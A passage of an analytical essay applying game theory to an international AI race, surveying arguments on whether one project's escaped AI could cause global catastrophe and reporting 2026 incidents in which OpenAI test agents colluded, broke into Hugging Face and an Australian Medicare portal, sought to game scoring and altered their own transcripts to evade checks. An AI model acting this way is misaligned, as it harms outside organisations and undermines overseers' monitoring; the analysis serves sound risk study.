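The game changes when the chance that defence fails passes about 56%. Two governments could therefore agree on all the risks inside the project and still face different games, because one of them trusts the rest of the world to contain a loss of control.

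The steps also depend on one another. A system that can escape its developers is probably harder than average for anyone else to stop, so using the chance of failed defence for a typical AI system will make c1 too low. Suppose half of the systems that escape are far ahead of every other AI and overcome defence 90% of the time, while the other half are barely ahead and succeed 10% of the time. The average is 50%, as in the first example. The dispute is then about how often an escaped system would have a large lead.

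The figures for misalignment and loss of control have to describe a developer whose rival has held back, because any extra accidents from competition belong in c2.

The spread of an escaped AI to other states is the least disputed step. Fallout from a damaged reactor also crosses borders, but a power-seeking AI would actively try to escape the people containing it. Software is easy to copy, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems during a test. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped system could send foreign governments its source code, engineering instructions and a promise of world domination, and would have little to lose by doing so. Some states might then help it spread.

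A disaster that stayed within one country would resemble Grace's Trojan horse, which harms only the city that lets it in. Suppose each project has a 20% chance of ruining its own country, only the winner's AI matters, and a state whose rival ruins itself gets a payoff of 0. A state whose rival is racing should then race too if such a disaster would have more than an 11% chance of spreading beyond the rival's borders.

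### Carlsmith's premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets out a longer chain of claims. It argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. It also argues that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. In the remaining steps, some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, and their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, which would be an existential catastrophe.

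Each of the six premises is conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith put the chance that all of them hold at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Both figures allow for the possibility that nobody builds such systems by 2070, so neither is an estimate of c1, which is conditional on a state racing to build one.

Carlsmith's six premises also cover catastrophes that no single project could cause. The fifth says that power-seeking will disempower humanity "in aggregate", and he rejects the assumption that one system must take over the world. Many competing systems might together leave humans with no say, just as chimpanzees have none even though no single human rules the planet. Someone could therefore accept all six premises and still doubt that one project would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

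*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), by Rose Hadshar, likewise treats power-seeking and permanent disempowerment as separate claims. Evidence that a system seeks power therefore supports the early steps of the argument but does little to show whether anyone could stop the system.

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI system is seeking power and stopping it from gaining that power. Correction can be easy, as when a laboratory sees its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is much harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Even then, the system would have to get computing power, money, and the use of machines or human workers while people were looking for it. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. The system's success at hacking would depend on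 the defences at the time, which may be much better than today's.

### The case that one project is enough

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a single builder is enough to kill everyone, including people in a state that held back. On this view c1 is close to 100%, and a second racer can add almost nothing to the risk. The game is still a stag hunt, but holding back requires hardly any trust. If the risk is 95% whether one state races or both do, a state should hold back if it sees even a 1% chance that its rival will too.

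Rendall and colleagues cite the book when they discuss whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent. They suggest that people speculating about this might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to distrust defences that seem sufficient today, but a weaker reason to be nearly certain they would fail, because not knowing how an opponent could win doesn't establish how likely it is to win. Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. Humans will also have some control over how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

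In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on misalignment. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that the "inevitable winner" of a race to build it is AI itself, and that AGI will absorb power instead of giving it to its makers. Such a system might work hundreds of times faster than people, and he doubts that anyone could control a system they can't understand or predict. Many of the dangers would therefore remain even if developers solved the alignment problem.

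For Aguirre, then, misalignment is hardly a separate step, and loss of control follows from success. But he says people will either give power to the AI or have it taken from them. A single system could take power from everyone, whereas giving it away would involve companies and governments in many countries, each deciding to rely on AI. A state could refuse to do so at home, though it might fall behind. His argument for c1 is therefore strongest if the system takes power by force.

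Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma starts from the racers' own assumptions, which leave racers little room to dispute that an escaped system would overcome other states' defences. A decisive advantage would have to hold against every other advanced AI system and any plausible coalition of armies and AI systems. A government that races for such an advantage must therefore believe that nobody else's defences could stop its system. On that assumption, defences would almost always fail if the system escaped. With the other example figures unchanged, c1 would be close to 18%, well above the point at which racing alone stops being tempting.

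An AI system that no rival could defeat while it worked for a government could still be vulnerable after escaping that government's control. The government would give it data centres, factories, soldiers and legal protection, while an escaped system might have to acquire all of these in secret. This difference matters much less if the government has already connected the system to its weapons and factories, as a government seeking a military advantage would presumably want to do.

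### Fearon's countermeasures

The political scientist James Fearon gives detailed reasons to doubt that superintelligence would be unstoppable in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND. He argues that a state without AGI could preserve its nuclear deterrent against a state that has it. The state without AGI could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use printed tables of random codes, hide submarines among decoys, or place weapons in the attacker's country in advance. To destroy all its forces at once, the attacker would need thousands of steps to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse.

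He also proposes limits on any superintelligence. It couldn't break the laws of physics or predict the result of a coin that a general tosses in a private room. It couldn't forecast events that depend on vast numbers of interactions it can't observe. Even a brilliantly designed weapon would need factories and trained people before anyone could use it.

Fearon calls the opposing style of argument "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, no policy can protect against it. He imagines an exchange in which an AGI takes over a nuclear command system, and the reply is to disconnect the system. When the AGI then brainwashes or blackmails the staff, he admits he is "not sure what could be done". But he doesn't think unlimited powers would justify racing either, because no state could trust even its own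 leaders with them.

Fearon writes about one government using AGI against another, and says he has no considered views on AI that acts on its own. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, sets aside the possibility of AI starting wars by itself because he considers it unlikely and avoidable in the near term. Some of the countermeasures would work better than others against a runaway system.

| Countermeasure | Against a rival government with AGI | Against a runaway system |
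|---|---|---|
| Threat of nuclear retaliation | Endangers its cities | Has no obvious target, since copies could be in many countries |
| Disconnected command systems | Keep out hackers | Keep it out unless it can persuade or threaten the staff |
| Decisions by coin toss | Hide the plan | Hide the plan |
| Time needed to build weapons | Delays an attack | Delays an attack unless it already runs factories or needs only a pathogen |

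Fearon's main argument rests on retaliation, the measure that carries over least well to a runaway system. Pathogens are another weak point, and they worry Fearon. If AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious one, he thinks it obvious that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He can only hope that AGI would be as good at making vaccines and that governments could control access to it. A runaway system willing to use a pathogen could harm a nuclear-armed state without defeating its army.

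Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This answers people who dismiss superintelligence because nobody can describe it, but physics and missing information would still limit any kind of mind.

Fearon's doubts also reduce the value of winning the race. If getting AGI first wouldn't let a state conquer or coerce a nuclear-armed rival, winning might be worth only 0.2 and losing −0.2, instead of 1 and −1. Racing alone is then tempting only if c1 is below about 2.2%. In the most hopeful row of the table of examples, where defence fails only 10% of the time and c1 is 1.8%, T drops from 0.82 to about 0.03. A government that believes the rest of the world could easily contain a superintelligence therefore has little reason to fear a rival's project and little to gain from its own.

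### Time to respond

Gradual progress would make a decisive advantage less likely, as Katzke and Futerman argue. It should also help defenders against a runaway system, since weaker systems would fail first and people could learn from their failures. Carlsmith calls such early failures "warning shots" and thinks they would be valuable, especially if they came long before the most capable systems, but doubts they would be enough.

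Repeated warnings might lead developers to fix the underlying fault, but the warnings' chances of success aren't independent. If they were, and each of three warnings had a 60% chance, the fault would survive all three only about 6% of the time. Carlsmith points out that developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect, so the next test would look better although the fault remained. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which bids for power people would notice, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grew.

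Developers might also carry on even if they understood the warnings. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions remained a problem decades later. But AI could harm the people responsible for it sooner and more directly than climate change does, which gives developers a stronger motive to stop if they believe the warning applies to their own system.

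Slow progress therefore lowers the chance that defence fails, but not to near zero. Carlsmith doesn't assume fast progress in his argument. He would consider the human position tenuous if most of the best systems were seeking power and running most of science and the economy, even if this had come about gradually.

### Defenders with AI of their own

An escaped system might also face other AI systems nearly as capable as itself. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario of very rapid AI progress. If the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest could also have fitted buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He suggests that people might eventually have microscopic filters in their airways, and a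 system that produced instructions for adjusting their immune systems when a new pathogen was discovered.

Buterin's reply works well against anyone who imagines an attacker with futuristic powers and defenders with the technology of 2025. Carlsmith also expects defenders to have AI, including specialised systems that don't pursue goals of their own, and thinks escaped systems might fight each other. But Buterin's reply assumes that the second-strongest AI is close behind the strongest, that it works for people, and that they use it for defence in time.

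Rendall and colleagues cite an essay on the opposite side, Steven Byrnes's "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?" (2022), among the warnings that AI could favour attackers. One concern is that AI could help people invent new biological weapons. An attacking system would then have an easier task than a defending system of equal ability.

The odds depend heavily on whether the attacker survives a failed attack. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attacker can try twenty times, it succeeds 64% of the time. If each failure also gives defenders a 30% chance of finding and destroying the attacker, its chance falls to about 15%, even with unlimited attempts. A system with hidden copies in many countries would be closer to the first case. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, suggests that governments could account for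 how companies and countries use large amounts of computing power, leaving little unexplained "dark compute." He proposes this as a way to verify agreements, but it would also leave an escaped system fewer places to hide.

The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that does what its owners want might not be allowed to stop a hostile one, because its owners are liable for what it does and it must therefore stay within the law. An escaped system would face no such restrictions. A government could change its own laws in an emergency, but acting abroad would be harder. Destroying copies of a runaway system might mean breaking into foreign computers, possibly including the data centres of the rival that built it, and the rival might take this for sabotage.

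Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defence in conventional war once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find them. He thinks the net effect of equal capabilities in cyberspace is unclear. A runaway system would probably begin in cyberspace and would not need to cross any ground, so his guess about conventional war is less relevant here.

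### What holding back costs the defender

If the argument from strong defenders is right, and the best protection against a runaway AI is another AI of similar strength, a state that holds back may give up its own protection. It would lose the race and also be less able to survive the winner's mistakes.

Suppose each project has an 18% chance of producing a system that escapes and spreads, as in the first example. If both states race, each has an AI that can oppose the other's, and defence fails only 30% of the time. The projects' failures are independent, so c2 is 10.5% and P is −0.95. The table compares two assumptions about what happens if one state holds back.

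| If one state holds back | Chance that defence fails | c1 | T | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences stay as strong | 30% | 5.4% | 0.46 | −1.43 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Defences weaken | 80% | 14.4% | −0.44 | −2.15 | Stag hunt |

In the second row, restraint leaves the cautious state worse off. A second racer lowers the risk from 14.4% to 10.5%, even though its project could also fail. Unlike the careful racer that hopes to finish first, this state only has to stay close enough to stop the winner's system.

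A state that races alone also loses, because nobody else can catch its mistakes. That removes the temptation to race alone and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint can last. But each state would have to be more than 73% confident that the other will hold back before holding back itself. Weaker defences therefore make an agreement more attractive and a broken agreement more dangerous.

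The difficulty is smaller if holding back means refraining only from the most dangerous systems. Aguirre wants governments to stop the development of AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at the same time. They could still build what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable but stays under human control, and he expects it to be a source of defence and national power. Katzke and Futerman similarly point out that the United States could pursue a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. Many of Fearon's countermeasures don't require AGI, and some, such as air filters in buildings, work regardless of who designed them.

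No one knows whether such tools would be enough against a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that many writers recommend developing AI that favours defenders, but say more research is needed on whether and how this can be done. A state that kept large data centres for defence might also appear to its rival to be still racing.

The rival's incentives depend on whom the tools protect. Suppose the cautious state uses them to hunt down escaped systems anywhere, which cuts the chance of failed defence from 80% to 50%. The cautious state's payoff, S, improves from −2.15 to −1.72. But the tools also help protect the rival from its own accidents, so its payoff from racing, T, rises from −0.44 to 0.10 and it is again tempted to race.

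Suppose instead that the state protects only itself, with disconnected command systems and filters in its own buildings, and survives half of the catastrophes that ruin the racer. If surviving in this way is worth 0, S improves to about −1.50 and T stays at −0.44. Protecting only itself would be the better choice on both counts if the protection held. But a system that had already overrun one great power might keep growing, and the state would have to keep it out indefinitely.

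### A rival that keeps control

A lone racer that keeps control of its AI can still use it to defeat the cautious state. The racer would benefit from that victory but not from a catastrophe, and some defences work against only one of the two dangers. A government that tries to dominate a nuclear-armed state risks losing its own cities, and Fearon thinks the threat of retaliation would protect the weaker side's vital interests. The same threat would do little against an AI that no one controls. A nuclear power could therefore be fairly safe from a rival's victory and still be exposed to its rival's loss of control.

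A cautious state should therefore fear catastrophe more than defeat. With c1 at 14.4% and defeat valued at −1, catastrophe accounts for 60% of the expected loss from holding back alone. If nuclear weapons make defeat less harmful, with a value of −0.2, the share rises to 88%. Such a state gains little by racing to win, and its remaining reason to join the race is that it might need a comparable AI to defend itself.

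## What AI incidents show about harm beyond the developer

The arguments about c1 concern AI systems far more capable than any that exist. Weaker systems have already done lesser damage outside the companies that built them. In two well-documented cases from mid-2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, entered computers that they had no permission to use. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one.)

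| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | About 700 OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test | One OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines |
| When | From 11 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) |
| Who was affected | A company that hosts AI models and datasets | The government agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurer |
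| Country | United States | Australia |
| What the agents reached | Internal datasets and credentials | Unpublished aggregate statistics and internal files |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, almost two months later |
| How it ended | Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI later stopped the test runs | The agency took the portal offline on 15 September |

### The attack on Hugging Face

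ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw to retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. To find the limits of its models' abilities, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards in its public products. Most of the damage came from agents running a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

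OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigate how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway, and about 700 joined the attack.

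When OpenAI (2026) first admitted responsibility on 21 July, it thought the agents had broken into another company to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI later confirmed that the program did not check for this, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

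METR's figures are estimates. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

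Hugging Face noticed an intrusion by a swarm of automated agents before the developer of the model behind them did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion, but that it didn't know whose model the agents were using. They had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It rebuilt the affected machines and informed the police.

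OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. By then the agents had spent most of a week attacking OpenAI's internal research network and had used four accounts on four other online services. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

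The clean-up offers some support for Buterin's view that defenders will have AI of their own. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A Chinese developer's model therefore helped an American company deal with an American developer's accident, which is a small example of a second developer reducing the harm from the first. However, a model that anyone can download could also help attackers.

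### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began when OpenAI set an agent to research public spending on medicines, a task unrelated to hacking. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent failed to get unpublished data from one Australian institute and then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had opened patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor".

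Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. The team waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the message about a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

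OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* on 28 September 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The government therefore depended on a foreign company to tell it what the company's AI had done on government computers.

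On 10 November the government accepted a review's recommendations, including compulsory reporting of such incidents. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government will also create an AI safety regulator. *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (Infobae, 2026) notes that the official statement gave no deadlines or penalties and did not define what counts as an out-of-control model.

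### Other incidents

The Medicare breach was one of many. By the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. It had also confirmed that agents reached data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, though some of that data was already public. Marles had said in September that the agents' contact with three other Australian sites looked normal, so the number of sites visited overstates the harm.

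Better monitoring seems to have shortened the delay. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, which let it warn the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another case of unauthorised access. According to Infobae, the state's premier said an agent had entered a research database at the crime statistics office.

Information Age reports that agents from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, have also broken into other organisations' websites. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

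### Harm without a rival's involvement

No rival took part in the Hugging Face attack or the Medicare breach, and no one at OpenAI intended either. In each case, one developer's system harmed an organisation that was not involved in the project. The Hugging Face attack is evidence of harm outside the company but not outside the country, since Hugging Face is American, while the Medicare breach also crossed a border.

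Australia is not racing to build superintelligence, but that did not protect it. Australia works closely with American technology companies, but the example may still apply to a rival such as China. The agent went to an Australian site because its question concerned Australia, and a question about Chinese spending on medicines might have led it to a Chinese one.

Between hostile states, such an accident could look like an attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and Australia knew nothing until OpenAI's email arrived. Australia could complain to a friendly company, but a hostile government that found an American AI agent in its health insurer's computers, with no explanation from the developer, would have good reason to suspect espionage. If it retaliated, one state's project could start a conflict even though the other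 state had held back from the race.

The incidents therefore count against the simplest version of the collision story, in which a player who yields is safe from the other's recklessness. They don't rule out chicken, because c1 is the probability of a catastrophe and none of the incidents was one. The game could still be chicken even if one racer alone created a real risk of catastrophe, as long as a second racer added enough danger.

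### From small harms to catastrophe

The damage was limited, and people could contain it. OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of their tests, but they depended on the company's own computers, so it could stop them by ending the test runs. OpenAI describes agents breaking into other companies' servers, but not copying their models to computers elsewhere, which could have let them keep running after OpenAI shut them down.

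The models also had narrow aims. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on the test. Some agents went further, neglecting their own tasks and collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This resembles, on a small scale, the pattern that worries Rendall and colleagues, in which a system gathers power because power helps with almost any aim. Other agents declined to join the attack, and a few tried to prevent the transfer of private data.

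More troublingly, METR found that agents had done extensive research into altering the transcripts of their own work, which people use to check on them. The agents did this because they expected the scoring program to read the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had succeeded in some places, though only on a small scale. If a more capable system could do this reliably, its developer might not know that anything had gone wrong.

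Ordinary precautions might have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI retested its models with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both results come from the company responsible, which had improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident. They suggest developers can make today's models much safer, but the same precautions might not work on a superintelligence.

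The number of incidents that ended without disaster doesn't settle the question either. If 100 independent incidents had each had a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one every time would have been only about 0.6%, so the lack of a catastrophe would be strong evidence that the risk per incident was lower. If the risk were 1%, the chance of avoiding one every time would have been 37%, and the evidence would be much weaker. For models as limited as these, the risk may be close to zero, in which case the count would be accurate about current models but almost useless for predicting what much stronger ones could do.

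Near misses can still be useful warnings. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators gave a similar personal view and added that it might be the last one we get. Carlsmith worried that warnings might become rarer as systems learned which bids for power people would notice. The Hugging Face attack was easy to study because the agents left tens of thousands of messages behind. Nobody in Australia detected the Medicare breach, which suggests that the Hugging Face attack is a poor guide to how often people would catch a system that left no messages.

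### Haste as a possible cause

If competition made OpenAI careless, a rival contributed indirectly to the harm, but the company does not say this happened. It blames training that reinforced cheating, agents that persisted with impossible tasks and took up one another's goals, missing safeguards in its internal tests, and slow reactions to early warnings. METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour between late June and mid-July, so it provides no independent evidence of why the company took the precautions it did. OpenAI would also have little reason to admit that it had hurried, so its silence is only weak evidence that competition played no part.

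Some facts are consistent with haste. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not this test. Its wish to measure the models' full abilities explains why it let them attempt dangerous tasks, but not why nobody was watching, since monitoring need not have limited what the models could do. OpenAI says the controls it has added since, including a pause in some training, have delayed its research. So speed and safety conflicted, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed in their model.

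Other facts suggest ordinary error. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment before using it and believed it was secure. Information about the first signs did not get from the staff who saw them to the leaders who needed to know, which can happen in an organisation under no pressure. If Kwon's explanation is right, the email to Australia was late because of too much caution about the facts.

Rendall and colleagues cite the OpenAI and METR reports, and an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They also expect a race to lower safety standards, but they don't present these incidents as proof of that. A developer with no competitors could also have AI systems that break rules.

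The reason developers are careless matters because it can change which game the states are playing. Suppose a careless project has a 12% risk of catastrophe and a careful one has a 1% risk. If two careless projects fail independently and either failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, c2 is about 22.6%. With d at 9, the game is chicken if developers are careless only when they have a rival, since c1 is then 1%. If they are careless with or without a rival, c1 is 12% and the game is harmony. An accident during a race is compatible with either explanation, and only a developer's behaviour after its rival had stopped could show which is right.

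## Nuclear precedents for danger from one side alone

No AI project has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate c1 by counting past cases. The history of nuclear weapons offers two older examples of the same fear, that one country could ruin the whole world, including itself, without an enemy doing anything. In Russell's nuclear game of chicken, by contrast, a disaster required two stubborn governments. During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. In the early 1980s, climate scientists asked whether smoke from burning cities might destroy the harvests of the country that had bombed them.

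### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. Bethe recalled that in Berkeley in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it. Such a bomb is hot enough to make some light atomic nuclei fuse. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

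Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates this meeting to July 1943, a year later than Bethe did, and places it at a Michigan lake where Compton was on holiday. The two men feared that Germany was also working on a bomb, so they decided to carry on while others worked out the risk.

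Bethe did a first calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. Emil Konopinski then studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. He, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in report LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first explosions. It stayed secret until 1973.

The physicists compared how fast fusion would add energy to the hot air with how fast the air would lose energy through radiation from its electrons, which escapes because air is very transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. Wherever the physicists were unsure of a number, they chose the more dangerous value, assuming, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature.

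The safety margin narrowed at temperatures of around 100 billion degrees. But igniting the atmosphere would have required heating a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, which would have taken the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of material. The bomb in the first test, Trinity, held about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a larger sphere, the radiation would also carry off extra energy by colliding with electrons, which is known as the Compton effect.

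The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, ruled out a spreading explosion in the air or the sea. They calculated that the oceans could burn only if seawater held twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it does and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

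### The threshold Compton may not have set

Few people outside the project had heard of the problem until the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about it in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after interviewing Compton. As Nautilus retells her article, Compton decided that the work should continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan instead writes that Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Buck quoted Compton as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

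Bethe rejected the story. He thought Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton, and he insisted that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. If Buck copied them, they may still reflect Compton's views, but the threshold has weak support. Bethe had been more cautious earlier, telling the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

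In the AI model, racing alone is tempting only when c1 is below 1/(1 + d). A limit of three in a million, if Compton did set one, would therefore mean that the builder regarded catastrophe as about 333,000 times as bad as winning was good. With a limit of one in three million, the ratio would be about 3 million. A government that applied either ratio to AI would find racing alone unattractive at any risk people seriously discuss.

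A second builder would have added almost nothing to the danger of igniting the atmosphere. Nitrogen behaves the same way everywhere, so if the first bomb didn't ignite the air, a similar one wouldn't either. If the first bomb did ignite it, nobody would survive to build another. The danger with one builder (c1) is therefore practically equal to the danger with two (c2), which rules out a game of chicken.

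This is a problem for the remark about the Nazis. If Germany had been about to test its own bomb, it would have taken the same risk even if the Americans had held back. Accepting defeat would have avoided the risk only if Germany could have won without a bomb or would have given up its own.

Germany never came close to testing a bomb. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely and got no clear answer. Speer wrote later that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. According to Nautilus, though, Germany spent its money elsewhere because its scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

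The Americans tested their first atomic bomb in July 1945. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets beforehand on whether it would ignite the atmosphere, and James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly wondered whether it had when he saw the flash. The project did calculations because of this possibility, but there is no sign that it delayed the bomb.

### How smoke could cool the climate

The second danger comes from fires. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that a nuclear war would fill the lower atmosphere with smoke. In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, Toon, Robock and Turco (2008) recall how Turco, Toon and colleagues extended this work and discovered what they called nuclear winter. Their 1983 study is often known as TTAPS, after the initials of its five authors, who included the astronomer Carl Sagan.

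A nuclear explosion above a city starts fires over a wide area. If they merge into a firestorm, the rising hot air can carry soot more than ten kilometres up, into the stratosphere. There it is above the rain that would wash it out, so it can stay for years. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and leaves the ground below darker and colder. Past nuclear tests had no such effect because they were spread over many years and took place in deserts, on coral atolls and in other places with little to burn.

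The TTAPS group modelled several dozen wars. In its main case, 10,400 explosions released 5,000 megatons. In one of the smallest, 1,000 weapons totalling 100 megatons burned the centres of 100 cities. The main case was much worse, but the small war, which used only 0.8% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals, still temporarily cooled land in the northern hemisphere by roughly 10°C, about as much as an ice age.

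The crude, one-dimensional model let smoke move up and down but not sideways, and it ignored most of the warmth that winds would bring from the oceans. Sagan expected a fuller model to show about 30% less cooling. Large studies later in the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions but still found that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic cooling.

### An attack that needs no answer

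Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, argued that an attack meant to destroy the other side's land-based weapons would probably ruin the attacker's own climate, "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate". Such an attack would need at least 2,200 warheads and perhaps 4,500, because each target needs two or three. Sagan put the threshold for a climatic disaster very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. He imagined the wind bringing the cold to the attacker about ten days after its victory.

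Ordinary deterrence depends on the victim firing back. Sagan's argument applies even if the victim doesn't, so it changes T, the payoff from attacking alone. The table below shows the effect using the AI model's payoffs. A successful attack is worth 1, suffering one is worth −1, and a ruined climate is worth −9 to both sides. A war in which both attack is assumed always to ruin the climate, and only the chance that a single attack does so varies.

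| Chance that one side's attack ruins the climate | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | −1 | −9 | Chicken |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.4 | −9 | Chicken |
| 25% | −1.5 | 0 | −3 | −9 | Harmony |
| 50% | −4 | 0 | −5 | −9 | Harmony |

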